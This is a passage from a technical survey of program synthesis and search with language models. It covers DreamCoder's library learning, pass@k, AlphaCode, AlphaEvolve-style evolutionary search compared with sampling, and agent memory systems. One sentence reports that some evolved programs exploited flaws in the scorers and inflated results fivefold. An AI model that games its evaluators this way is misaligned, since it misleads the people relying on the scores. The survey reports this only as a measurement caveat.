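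The LEAPS system first learns from randomly generated programs to place programs with similar behaviour near each other in a continuous space. For a new task, it samples points in that space, decodes them into programs and runs them. It then samples closer to the points whose programs earned the most reward. Unlike MAPO's policy, the learned component is not retrained for each task.

Trivedi and colleagues took programs found on small grids, 12 by 12 for climbing stairs and 8 by 8 for a maze, and ran them unchanged on 100 by 100 grids. The programs earned the full reward of 1.00 on both tasks. A neural controller given the same limited observations scored 1.00 on the small maze but only 0.04 on the large one. The controller also failed on the large stairs grid, but we can learn little about the effect of size from that, because it had scored only 0.13 on the small one.

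This result shows that a finished program can generalise to new inputs, but not that LEAPS can find unfamiliar kinds of programs. The other tasks suggest that it has trouble finding them. Collecting a marker from every square requires a program longer and more complex than most of the random ones in training. LEAPS scored 0.45 on that task, half the 0.90 scored by a neural controller that could see the whole grid.

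### Current models on composed problems

Researchers cannot withhold a combination from the training of today's strongest models, but they can measure how the models perform as more problems are joined together. *CodeWalk* (2026) does this by joining small programming problems that have verified solutions into larger tasks of any chosen depth, without using a language model to build them.

Some decline is unavoidable, because a model that solved each part 95% of the time and made independent mistakes would solve a ten-part task only 60% of the time. But *CodeWalk* found that interference between the parts also hurt frontier models. Their performance fell substantially with depth, and failures on the separate problems did not fully explain the drop. Like the small Transformers that could take and sort but failed when a running total came first, these models could sometimes solve the parts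 but not the whole task.

Training Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on its own successful attempts at the composed problems raised its score by up to 34.1 percentage points. At least for a model of that size, much of the difficulty therefore came from its training rather than a fixed limit of the network.

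## How much of the success comes from search?

The Neural Language Interpreter solved none of the unfamiliar shifts with its first guess, but it solved nearly all of them after a gradient search that left its trained weights unchanged. A system whose first guess is weak can therefore still find the right program if it tries enough alternatives. The number it must try depends on the language, the length of the program and what the model has learned.

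### Breadth to the power of depth

Suppose a DSL has 20 functions and a task needs eight of them in sequence. Ignoring the functions' arguments, there are 20⁸ candidate programs, or 2.56 × 10¹⁰. A computer that tests a million programs per second needs about seven hours to try them all, and each extra step multiplies that time by 20. In *DreamCoder*, Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020) describe the difficulty of search as roughly breadth to the power of depth, where breadth is the number of functions with a high probability at each choice and depth is the size of the program.

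A trained model can reduce the breadth of the search. If it narrows each choice to 5 functions, 5⁸ candidates remain, or 390,625, which the same computer can check in less than half a second. A library of functions can reduce the depth instead. If adding five functions halves the program's length, there are 25⁴ candidates, also 390,625. With both, the number falls to 5⁴, or 625.

Narrowing the choice to five functions risks leaving out one the program needs. If the model's five include the right function 95% of the time, independently for each choice, they include it for all eight choices only 66% of the time. A library that reduces the number of choices to four raises this to 81%, so it also limits the damage from the model's mistakes.

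DreamCoder combines a neural network that guides its search with a library that it builds from earlier solutions. Using this library, it finds a program that sorts a list in five function calls, and the search takes under ten minutes. The same program needs 32 calls in the original language, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding it by brute force would take more than 10⁷² years.

*DeepCoder* (2016) is an early case of learned guidance. As *Learning to Infer Graphics Programs from Hand-Drawn Images* (2017) describes it, the network uses the specification to estimate the probability that each component of the DSL appears in the simplest correct program. The network does not write the program itself. A conventional search uses these estimates to look for it. One version, Sort-and-Add, starts with only the most probable functions and adds the next most probable ones each time the search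 fails.

With 20 functions in batches of five, Sort-and-Add first tries 5⁸ programs, then 10⁸, 15⁸ and 20⁸. If the ten most probable functions include everything the program needs, the search ends after at most 100 million candidates, about 1/255 of all possible programs. If the network ranks a necessary function last, the search may go through all four stages, and so try every possible program. That takes 28.3 billion candidates, only 10% more than a search without a network.

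### Drawing many programs from a language model

A language model that writes Python has far too many possible programs to enumerate, so the usual search is to sample from the model repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a probability p = 0.02 of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the probability that at least one of k = 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

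Researchers do not know p, so they draw n programs, with n at least as large as k, and count the number c that pass the tests. Chen and colleagues at OpenAI popularised the following estimator in 2021, in their paper on the Codex model:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. The fraction is the share of all groups of k that contain no correct program. Every such group is a fair sample of k attempts, so the average over all groups is unbiased. For example, if one of four programs is correct and k = 2, three of the six possible pairs contain it, and the estimate is 50%. Putting c/n in place of p in the first formula gives 44%, and this shortcut is too low on average.

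Pass@k assumes that something can recognise the correct program among the k candidates, which is easy with a reliable checker and hard without one.

### Choosing which programs to submit

AlphaCode, which Li, Choi and colleagues at DeepMind presented in 2022, had to select programs without access to a contest's hidden tests. It generated up to a million programs per problem and ran them on the few examples in the problem statement. About 99% failed these examples, but thousands could still remain, and only ten could be submitted.

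A second model then generated new inputs, and AlphaCode put the remaining programs that gave the same outputs on all of them into the same cluster. It submitted one program from each of the largest clusters. This avoided submitting several versions of the same program, and it favoured answers that appeared independently in many samples. A common misreading of the problem can also produce a large cluster, so agreement is only indirect evidence of correctness. In simulated contests on the website Codeforces, AlphaCode ranked about midway among the human entrants.

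Later systems moved much of this work into the model's own reasoning. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares the two approaches on problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. A specialised version of o1 used a hand-designed selection procedure that clustered and ranked thousands of samples. The later o3 model scored far higher without that procedure, under the same limit of 50 submissions. In some answers, o3 wrote a slow but simple solution and compared its outputs with those of the fast one. The system still drew many samples, but each now included some checking. The comparison does not hold compute equal, and o3 was also a stronger model.

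### Editing programs that scored well

Independent samples cannot build on one another, but in evolutionary search, a language model receives a program that has already scored well and proposes a change to it. An automatic scorer runs the new version, and the system stores the result for later rounds. The score is a number, such as the size of a construction or the speed of a program, so an imperfect program can still be worth improving.

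FunSearch, from Google DeepMind, established this approach. One of its results, published in *Nature* in 2024, concerned cap sets, which are sets of points on a special kind of grid with no three in a line. The largest known cap set in eight dimensions had 496 points until FunSearch found a program that constructs one with 512.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor to FunSearch. In each round, the system takes a parent program and several others from a database and puts them into a prompt with their scores. A language model writes an edit to the parent, and the system runs the edited program and adds it to the database. Each candidate gets easy tests before hard ones, so weak programs use little computing time. FunSearch evolved single functions of up to 10 or 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can change whole files of several hundred lines.

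AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method needs 64, and applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice needs 49. Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. It also found a better scheduling rule for Google's data centres.

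Much of the newer work uses a few of the same problems. In one, a program must place 26 circles in a unit square without overlap and make the sum of their radii as large as possible. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) applies a very simple search to this problem. It draws a batch of edits to the best program so far, keeps the best of them if it scores at least as well, and discards everything else. ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from 2025, has a much more elaborate procedure for choosing parent programs and rejecting near-duplicates.

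| System | Result | Reported search cost |
|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions | typically millions of samples |
| AlphaEvolve | 4 × 4 complex matrices in 48 multiplications | typically thousands of samples |
| ShinkaEvolve | 26 circles, sum of radii 2.63598 | 150 rounds, about $12 |
| Hill Sampling | 26 circles, sum of radii 2.635983085 | 7,168 samples, under five hours on eight H100 chips |
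| Hill Sampling | Erdős' minimum-overlap problem, 0.380898 (lower is better) | 35,840 samples, 12 hours on eight H100 chips |

The table reports the systems' resource use in different units, so it does not rank them by efficiency. For example, FunSearch used small models, while AlphaEvolve uses large ones and can use around 100 hours of computing to test one candidate.

Some of the records are also very close. AlphaEvolve's circle packing scored 2.635863, about 0.005% below Hill Sampling's score. The previous published record, from a system called ThetaEvolve, was below Hill Sampling's by less than one part in a hundred million. On the minimum-overlap problem, Hill Sampling improved on AlphaEvolve's 0.380923 but not on the 0.380876 of TTT-Discover, which used a larger model and trained it during the search.

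These costs leave out human work. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, users must supply working code and the measures for scoring changes to it. Choosing those measures can be slow. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months working out the constraints and rewards that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

### Sampling and evolution at equal cost

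Evolutionary search contributes to success only if it does better than independent sampling on the same budget. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) gave each method $20 per problem on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve work. Independent sampling matched or beat the evolutionary method ShinkaEvolve on four of them. A second baseline, which showed the model earlier programs chosen at random from those that had run without errors, regardless of score, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. The researchers could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so some of the individual wins may be luck.

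In one experiment by Gideoni and colleagues, how people set up the problem mattered more than the search method. The task was to lower a bound in an uncertainty inequality. With the original formulation, every method improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem to cover a larger class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482 on the same budget. Expert advice in the prompt also helped. ShinkaEvolve reached its earlier circle-packing result in all three runs with the advice and in one of three without it.

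Most studies match methods by the number of programs they generate, which is a poor measure of computation. An evolutionary prompt contains the parent and other stored programs, while an independent sample needs only the task description. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in 600 runs of three evolutionary systems, all with GPT-5-mini. One evolved program used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, and one independent sample used between 4,000 and 6,000.

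The next table shows evolution's score divided by the score of independent sampling. Each range covers the three systems, OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve. A value of 1.05 means evolution scored 5% higher.

| Task | Cost of an evolved program, in samples | Equal number of programs | Equal number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles | 6.0 | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 |
| Planning data transfers | 5.8 | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 |
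| Circle packing | 4.6 | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 |
| Scheduling transactions | 7.2 | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 |
| Scheduling language models | 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At equal tokens, evolution leads by more than 5% only on the Heilbronn problem, which is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues suggest that solutions to this problem can be improved in many successive steps, so editing a good program keeps producing better ones. On the other tasks, a fresh sample is almost as good and uses far fewer tokens. These figures exclude programs that exploited flaws in the scorers, one of which had made evolution look five times as good as sampling.

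A lead of 4% can still be important. On circle packing, that is hundreds of times the gap between AlphaEvolve's result and the current record. Independent sampling had also stopped improving there, with no gain from the last doubling of samples, while evolution was still improving. The comparison covers only about a fifth of the evolutionary runs' budget, because Oved and colleagues had no more samples to compare with. Their results therefore support using sampling to reach a good program efficiently, but not to break records.

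Evolution had a clearer advantage in a small radio-network experiment. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) tested each method in ten runs of 64 programs. Prompting alone improved little after the first samples, while evolution continued to improve. The methods had the same program budget but did not use the same number of tokens, so evolution's advantage would probably be smaller if token use were equal.

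Luck complicates all such comparisons. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) calculated the expected best score of the same three systems for different numbers of runs, averaging over all possible groups of runs, which is the idea behind the pass@k estimator. On the data-transfer task, EvoX came last with one run and first with forty, because its typical run was worse than the other systems' but its rare good runs were better. A comparison based on a single run of each system would have ranked AdaEvolve first.

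### What the archive contributes

The archive of good programs is a memory, like MAPO's buffer, but the model is given the stored programs in its prompt and is not trained on them. Large archives are meant to preserve variety, because a program with a mediocre score may contain an idea that later leads to better results than building on the current best program.

Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, tested whether this works. A harness is the software around a model that controls what goes into its prompts and what happens to its answers. They compared 30 harnesses on 12 combinations of model and problem, using more than 3.1 million generated programs. Every harness could generate the same number of programs. The baseline kept only the best program so far, as Hill Sampling does.

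Choosing parents from a larger set of top programs gave no significant gain on any of the 12 combinations. Returning to a random earlier program 20% of the time beat resampled runs of the baseline on most combinations in 91% of comparisons, but this was no longer significant once Gupta and colleagues corrected for the number of harnesses they had tested. The full OpenEvolve design, with several populations and extra programs in the prompt, beat the baseline on most combinations in only 3% of comparisons. It also needs longer prompts, so it would probably look even worse in a comparison at equal tokens.

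Dividing the budget according to early results did help. A run's score at the halfway point predicted its final score well, so Gupta and colleagues started 12 runs with different harnesses and cut them to five, two and finally one as scores came in. This averaged 85.75%, against 84.35% for five full runs of the baseline on the same total budget. The improvement is modest, but nobody has to know the best harness in advance.

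The current best program can be a useful memory. In *Lineage Is Memory*, Yang and Shi (2026) compared editing the best version so far with returning to the original version in every round. Both methods had eight evaluations for prompts and twelve for code. Across seven tasks, editing the best version raised accuracy on held-out cases by 0.238 on a scale from 0 to 1. With only four failed cases as feedback, it also did better than returning to the original with a summary of every failure.

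Each rule the model finds stays in the text, so the cases it solves drop off the list of failures and the next round shows new ones. Only two of the seven tasks involved code, and Yang and Shi designed most of the seven so that the starting version lacked rules that the model could learn only from the feedback. Such tasks favour a method that accumulates rules. When a good model can solve a problem in one attempt, there is less to carry over from one round to the next.

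Much of the search seems to be wasted. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of 100 rounds each, from four systems. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines that the model added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier in the same chain of edits. An archive of programs does not prevent this repetition, because it does not show the model which changes have already failed. The final program was usually only four to six edits away from the starting one, so most rounds went into branches that did not lead to it.

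Many late improvements also came from adjusting numbers in a program rather than from new ideas. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of the mathematical runs and tuned their constants with a standard optimiser, using only 24 evaluations per program. In 13 of 15 cases, this matched or beat the best score of the whole run. In those cases, the language model had already produced a good program structure by mid-run, and tuning the constants was enough to reach that score.

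### Training the model on what the search finds

Evolutionary search usually leaves the model unchanged, so the search starts from scratch on each new problem. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) describes SOAR, a method that also trains the model on the search results. Its tasks are ARC puzzles, in which a few pairs of coloured grids show a transformation and the solver must apply it to a new grid. SOAR samples Python programs for each puzzle, runs them and has the model repair the promising ones. It then fine-tunes the model on writing and repairing programs, and searches again with the improved model.

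Most candidates are wrong, but SOAR can still learn from them. Suppose the puzzle requires reflecting a grid and the model writes a program that rotates it. The program fails, but it correctly solves a different puzzle whose outputs are the rotated grids. SOAR replaces the original outputs with those the program produced and adds the new puzzle and its solution to the training data. MAPO would have given the same program a reward of 0 and stored nothing.

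SOAR solved 52% of the public ARC test puzzles when it combined several models. Search and learning both contributed to this result, since the trained models still sampled thousands of programs per puzzle. SOAR also trained on the test puzzles by searching on their example pairs, without access to the answers. The score therefore measures what the whole system can do with a lot of computation per puzzle, and is weaker evidence of what the model would write on its first attempt.

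Training does not help every search. Beck and colleagues tried evolution strategies, which make random changes to a model's weights and move the weights towards the changes that scored well. On circle packing, this raised the average score of the generated programs but lowered the best one. Sampling from the unchanged model did better, and Hill Sampling did better still. This is the same conflict between pass@1 and pass@k that Yue and colleagues found in reinforcement learning. SOAR has an advantage here because it learns from hundreds of puzzles, and what it learns from one may help with another.

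### The same model in two harnesses

The harness can change a score even when the model stays the same. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the grid puzzles with small interactive environments whose rules the system must discover by acting in them. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing context.

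Context management determines which parts of a long history remain available to the model, and in what form. It matters in these environments because an observation from an early move may explain what happens much later. It serves as memory within a single attempt, and it can make a large difference without changing the model's weights or storing earlier solutions.

ARC Prize compares models from different companies using the standard result, which comes from the same harness for every model. The higher result better indicates what Astra can do with software designed for it. The two percentages do not show how many tokens each harness used, so the difference could come from better use of the same compute or from using more compute.

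## Do stored functions and written lessons help with new problems?

Library learning and agent memory both carry material directly from old problems to new ones. Library learning extracts functions from solved problems and stores them for later programs to call. Agent memory keeps records of past attempts, which a language-model agent looks up while it works on a new task. By contrast, MAPO's buffer affects new questions only through the weights it helped to train, and context management gave GPT-6 Astra a better record of the attempt it was making. Library learning and agent memory can save work as long as the new problem has something in common with an old one and the system can find the relevant function or record.

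### How DreamCoder builds a library

DreamCoder starts with a small set of functions, an untrained network to guide its search, and typically 100 to 200 training tasks. It then cycles through three phases, which Ellis and colleagues call wake, abstraction and dreaming.

In the wake phase, DreamCoder tries to solve training tasks. The network reads a task's examples and estimates which functions the solution needs, and the search tries programs in order of their estimated probability. For each solved task, DreamCoder keeps up to five programs with the highest values of

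P[x | ρ] · P[ρ | L],

where x is the task, ρ the program and L the library. When the task consists of input-output examples, the first factor is 1 if the program gets them all right and 0 otherwise. The second factor is the product of the probabilities that the library assigns to the functions in the program, so longer programs tend to score lower.

In the abstraction phase, DreamCoder looks for code that its solutions share and turns it into new functions. It looks for the library with the smallest description length:

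−log P[L] + Σ_x min_ρ (−log P[x | ρ] − log P[ρ | L]).

The first term is the length of the library, which grows with the size of its definitions. The sum is over the solved tasks, and the minimum is over different ways of writing each solution. Since P[x | ρ] is 1 for a correct program, its logarithm is 0, and the sum reduces to the total length of the solutions when DreamCoder writes each one as briefly as the library allows.

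An invented example shows when a new function is worth adding. DreamCoder has solved ten tasks with programs of 16 calls each, using a library of 16 equally likely functions. Each call takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits to encode, so the ten programs take 640 bits. If all ten contain the same fragment of six calls, a new function can replace it. Its definition takes 24 bits, and each program shrinks to 11 calls. With 17 functions to choose from, each call now takes 4.09 bits, and the total falls to 474. If only two programs contain the fragment, the total is 637, a saving of just 3 bits. If only one does, the total rises to 658, and DreamCoder does not add the function. The real system also weights the length of definitions, so the exact threshold varies, but a function that would be called only once is unlikely to be added.

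Shared code can be hard to see because two programs may do the same thing in different ways. In one experiment, DreamCoder had written long recursive programs for two tasks, doubling every element of a list and subtracting one from every element. It searched about 10¹⁴ ways of rewriting them and found versions with a common part, known to programmers as map, which applies a function to each element of a list. Listing all the versions separately would take centuries, but DreamCoder can compute in minutes a structure of about a million nodes that stores them all by sharing their common parts.

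DreamCoder builds later functions from earlier ones. While learning to process lists, it first found filter, which keeps the elements that meet a condition. It used filter to define the maximum of a list, then used the maximum to define the nth largest element. The five-call sorting program uses the nth-largest function to take the largest element, then the second largest, and so on.

The dreaming phase retrains the network. A hundred or so tasks are too few for this, so DreamCoder invents more by running random programs built from its current library. It then solves the invented tasks by search and trains the network to predict those solutions rather than the random programs, which can be needlessly complicated. For example, a random program might sort a list twice, while the search finds one that sorts it once. Half of the training tasks are invented, and the other half are real tasks replayed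 so that the network does not forget how to solve them.

### How much the library helps on held-out tasks

Ellis and colleagues trained DreamCoder on 128 automatically generated text-editing tasks and tested it on 108 problems from a 2017 synthesis competition. Before training, it solved 3.7% of the test problems within ten minutes each. After training, it solved 79.6%, and the average search time fell from 235 seconds to 40. CVC4, the competition's best general-purpose system, had solved 82.4% with an hour and eight processors per problem. With the same time and processors, DreamCoder solved 84.3%. The competition supplied a separate set of hand-made functions for each problem, whereas DreamCoder used one learned library for all of them.

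These gains come from the library and the network together. To separate their effects, Ellis and colleagues tested DreamCoder without either its abstraction phase or its dreaming phase, and compared it with several other methods. One added complete solutions to the library instead of extracting shared parts. Another, plain enumeration, had 24 hours per task and tested up to 400 million programs. The full system solved the most held-out tasks in every domain. The difference was clearest in drawing pictures with a simulated pen and building towers of blocks, where DreamCoder solved nearly 100% of the tasks and no alternative solved more than 60%.

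This is good evidence that extracted functions help with new tasks, and help more than a store of complete solutions. Extra search is also unlikely to explain the result, because enumeration had a day for each task. Ellis and colleagues report that more tasks tend to be solved when libraries are deeper, with functions that call other learned functions (a correlation of 0.79). This is weaker evidence, because library depth and the number of solved tasks both tend to increase over training, whether or not one causes the other.

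Most of the held-out tasks were similar to the training tasks. For pictures and towers, Ellis and colleagues split one collection of tasks in half, so a circle-drawing function learned from the training half would probably be useful in the other. Learning also takes a lot of computation, typically about a day on 20 to 100 processors. In the most ambitious experiment, DreamCoder started with a few functions from the 1959 version of Lisp and had to develop the usual list operations itself. It solved all 20 tasks but took about five days on 64 processors.

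Choosing functions by description length can also produce ones that are too narrow. *Leveraging Language to Learn Program Abstractions and Search Heuristics* (Wong, Ellis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a program that draws a large hexagon. The system might extract a function that draws a polygon with any number of sides, but always of length 3. A programmer would make the length an argument too, but if every polygon in the tasks solved so far has sides of length 3, that argument makes each call longer without shortening anything else. The narrow function fits the training tasks as well as the general one would, much as a spurious program fits its examples.

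Their system, LAPS, adds written descriptions to the training tasks, such as "large six gon" for the hexagon. It learns which words go with which functions, and favours functions that correspond to a recurring word such as "gon". Wong and colleagues report that LAPS searches faster and generalises better than DreamCoder in three domains, even when the test tasks have no descriptions. LILO, a successor from 2024, uses a language model to write programs and a symbolic algorithm to extract shared functions.

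### Functions written by language models

Many newer systems have no separate compression step. They ask a language model to write functions that might be useful again, store them, and put some of them into later prompts. Two such systems for mathematics, TroVE and LEGO-Prover, had higher reported accuracy than comparable systems without a library. In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) checked whether the stored functions contributed to this improvement.

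TroVE writes Python programs to answer questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems. For each question it writes 15 programs and gives the most common answer. Five of the programs use no stored functions, five create a new function and five use one from TroVE's library. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues ran TroVE on 3,201 test questions. It ended up with 15 functions of its own and reused only two of them in correct solutions, a test for perfect squares (once) and a test for primes (twice).

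When TroVE wrote all 15 programs per question from scratch, without using stored functions, its accuracy improved on three of the four subjects tested, and two of the improvements were statistically significant. In number theory, for example, accuracy rose from 25.8% to 29.0%. TroVE's advantage over simpler methods probably came from sampling many answers and taking a vote.

LEGO-Prover writes formal proofs for Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof. The functions LEGO-Prover stores are lemmas, small theorems that a larger proof can use. One part of the system, the prover, breaks a problem into steps, lists lemmas that might help, retrieves stored ones and writes the proof. A second part, the evolver, runs alongside it, proving the listed lemmas and rewriting old ones to make them more useful.

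In the original experiments, LEGO-Prover produced over 20,000 lemmas. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues went through the published logs and found 1,233 of these lemmas in the prompts that led to successful proofs. Only one lemma appeared word for word in two proofs, and none appeared in more.

The same researchers ran new experiments in *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025). In the largest, they ran LEGO-Prover with GPT-4o-mini three times on the test set of miniF2F, a collection of competition mathematics problems. It produced 189 successful proofs. Thirteen contained a retrieved lemma word for word, so the model was able to use the lemmas it was given, but no lemma appeared in more than one proof.

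Berlot-Attwell and colleagues tested whether the model adapts old lemmas instead of copying them. They measured how much of a lemma they would have to delete or replace to make it match part of a proof, and compared the lemmas retrieved for that proof with others that LEGO-Prover had written but not retrieved. The retrieved lemmas were closer to the proof, as expected if the model was adapting them. But when they counted only lemmas that matched at least two proofs, the difference disappeared. The lemmas seem to have been too specific to help with more than one problem.

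LEGO-Prover also uses far more computation per attempt than its baseline, Draft-Sketch-Prove, which prompts the model to turn an informal proof into a formal one. An attempt cost about six times as much with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, and about 14 times as much with o3-mini. The original comparison gave both systems the same number of attempts. The next table shows the percentage of problems solved with equal attempts and with equal compute, using cost as a proxy for compute. The baseline had 100 attempts per problem with GPT-4o-mini and 50 with the other models.

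| Model | Part of test set | Baseline | LEGO-Prover, equal attempts | LEGO-Prover, equal compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | all | 35.9 | 25.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 23.1 | 29.3 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 10% | 19.4 | 27.8 | 15.3 |

With GPT-4o-mini, LEGO-Prover was behind even with the same number of attempts. With GPT-4o and o3-mini, it was ahead by six to eight points, but these leads disappeared at equal compute. The two stronger models were tested on only about 49 and 24 problems, so the remaining differences in the last column mean little. The GPT-4o-mini result is much more reliable because it covers the whole test set.

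A comparison with DreamCoder suggests one reason for the lack of reuse. DreamCoder draws its functions from several existing solutions and penalises each added definition, which discourages functions with only one use. LEGO-Prover writes lemmas in advance for a particular problem and stores any that Isabelle accepts, with no penalty for those that no other proof will need. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues recommend bringing back symbolic extraction, as LILO does, or training models with a reward for compression.

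The choice of problems may matter just as much. Competition problems are deliberately varied, and Python's standard libraries already contain many of the operations they share. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues therefore leave open whether TroVE and LEGO-Prover could learn a useful library from more repetitive tasks. Reuse can also be low outside mathematics. In its developers' experiments, DynaSaur, an agent that writes its own tools, seldom reused them on a test of general assistant tasks, although it had the highest score at the time.

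### Lessons from other kinds of coding tasks

An agent may not need exact reuse if it can learn from a description of what happened before. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such descriptions help with a different kind of task. Their agent worked on six benchmarks, including short programming problems, bug fixes in large projects and machine-learning research. For each benchmark, it could retrieve three records, all made from the other benchmarks.

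They recorded each past attempt in four formats. A trajectory contains the agent's commands and code and the computer's responses, but not the agent's reasoning. A workflow keeps a goal and the actions that served it. A summary describes the task, what the agent did, and why the attempt succeeded or failed. An insight is a general lesson with a title, a short description and some advice, and the model had instructions not to mention particular files or details. Another system, ReasoningBank, had introduced the insight format.

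The table gives pass@3 as a percentage, with GPT-5-mini as the model.

| Memory | All six benchmarks | Terminal-Bench 2 | MLGym-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 31.5 | 66.7 |
| Trajectories | 53.4 | 27.0 | 58.3 |
| Workflows | 53.8 | 34.8 | 58.3 |
| Summaries | 54.6 | 37.1 | 66.7 |
| Insights | 56.0 | 36.0 | 75.0 |

Insights raised the average by 3.7 points, and more general formats did better than more detailed ones. Trajectories also raised the average a little, but they lowered scores on Terminal-Bench 2, which tests command-line work, and MLGym-Bench, which tests machine-learning research.

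Kim and colleagues used a small number of tasks, at most 100 per benchmark and about 490 in all, and insights led to about 18 more being solved. Seven of these came from ReplicationBench, which tests scientific code. MLGym-Bench scores move in steps of one twelfth, so a change of 8.3 points there is probably a single task. The overall gain is more convincing because two other models also improved with insights, DeepSeek V3.2 by 2.6 points and Qwen3-Coder by 1.8.

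Kim and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the tasks that the agent solved only with insights. It attributed most of the gains to working habits, such as inspecting the code before editing it, making small changes and testing them, and only 5.5% to a transferred algorithm. For example, one insight from short contest problems was to write a few quick tests after each fix. The agent used it while repairing Django, a large web framework, and solved a task that it had failed without memory.

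The same generality lets one model use insights written by another. On three of the benchmarks, GPT-5-mini's average single-attempt success rate was 51.5% without memory, 52.8% with Qwen3-Coder's insights and 54.3% with its own.

Old records can also mislead. In one failure, the agent followed commands from a stored house-price task, but they did not suit the new task and the program crashed. In others, it relied on a familiar testing routine and stopped before checking the task's requirements. Kim and colleagues tried to prevent such mistakes by having a language model choose the most helpful records or rewrite them for the new task. Both methods did worse than retrieving the records with the most similar text. The researchers suggest that it is hard to tell at the start of a long task which advice the agent will need.

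### What plain retrieval can do

Turning past attempts into lessons takes extra computation, so the lessons should work better than the attempts themselves. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) compares the two and defines "memory tax" as what a system loses by processing its records instead of retrieving the originals.

Their coding test used BigCodeBench, a collection of Python tasks that require calls to many different libraries. The agent first collected experience from 992 tasks, then had one attempt at each of 148 harder ones with its memory fixed. Plain retrieval found the two earlier tasks with the most similar descriptions and added the full records of those attempts to the prompt. Four other systems processed the experience first. Memp writes step-by-step procedures, and G-Memory links past attempts to general insights in a graph. ReasoningBank extracts strategies from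 successes and failures, and SkillPro maintains a set of skills that it revises after feedback.

| Memory | Tasks solved, of 148 | pass@1 (%) | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 16.9 | 600 |
| Plain retrieval | 32 | 21.6 | 5,200 |
| Memp | 30 | 20.3 | 8,900 |
| G-Memory | 30 | 20.3 | 62,900 |
| ReasoningBank | 22 | 14.9 | 13,700 |
| SkillPro | 17 | 11.5 | 29,300 |

The token counts include each task's share of the tokens used to build the memory. Memp and G-Memory did better than no memory but solved two fewer tasks than plain retrieval, which is too small a difference to rank them. But G-Memory used 12 times as many tokens. ReasoningBank solved three fewer tasks than no memory, which could easily be chance, while SkillPro solved eight fewer, which is hard to dismiss as chance.

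All these results come from Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, which may write poor lessons or have trouble following good ones. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, ReasoningBank raised GPT-5-mini's average on three coding benchmarks from 58.4% to 60.1%.

Raw records did best here but worst in *Memory Transfer Learning*. One likely reason is that the agent's records in BigCodeBench came from earlier tasks of the same kind. A past program that calls the right library correctly is then a useful model, while a general lesson leaves out details the agent needs. The records in *Memory Transfer Learning* came from other benchmarks, so their details were more likely to be wrong for the new task. BigCodeBench also requires the whole program in one response, so advice about inspecting files and running tests is of little use. This explanation is tentative because no experiment has varied these conditions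 one at a time across the two studies.

Results on other tasks were mixed too. On AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate apps, plain retrieval and G-Memory both raised the score from 12.5% to 22.6%, while the other three systems scored between 10.7% and 14.3%. On a customer-service test, G-Memory reached 78%, compared with 69% for plain retrieval and 61% without memory. Processing can therefore help, but He and colleagues found no system that beat plain retrieval on every task.

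### How distillation loses evidence

A system that condenses its records must select what to keep before the next problem arrives. A lesson such as "check the library version" may be correct but omit the version number that made the earlier program work. If the system has deleted the original record, a later search can't recover that number.

A study by He and colleagues examined these losses, mostly with records of conversations instead of coding attempts. They traced 500 pieces of the original records to what each memory system had stored. MemoryOS preserved 98.4% of them in full, but Memory-R2 preserved only 72.6%. Some of the losses were subtle. A user had said that a backpack arrived on 20 January, but the stored note said that the user started using it on that date. The note could therefore not be used to answer a question about when the backpack arrived.

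Code histories have the same problem. One question was when a project had first added a certain file. The original record dated the change to 2016, and plain retrieval gave the right answer. A system called MemOS, which had summarised the record with a placeholder date, answered 2024. The summaries helped on another question, about the version number of a software package. MemOS had turned a series of technical changes into short dated sentences and used them to find the correct version, while plain retrieval missed the relevant change and found no answer.

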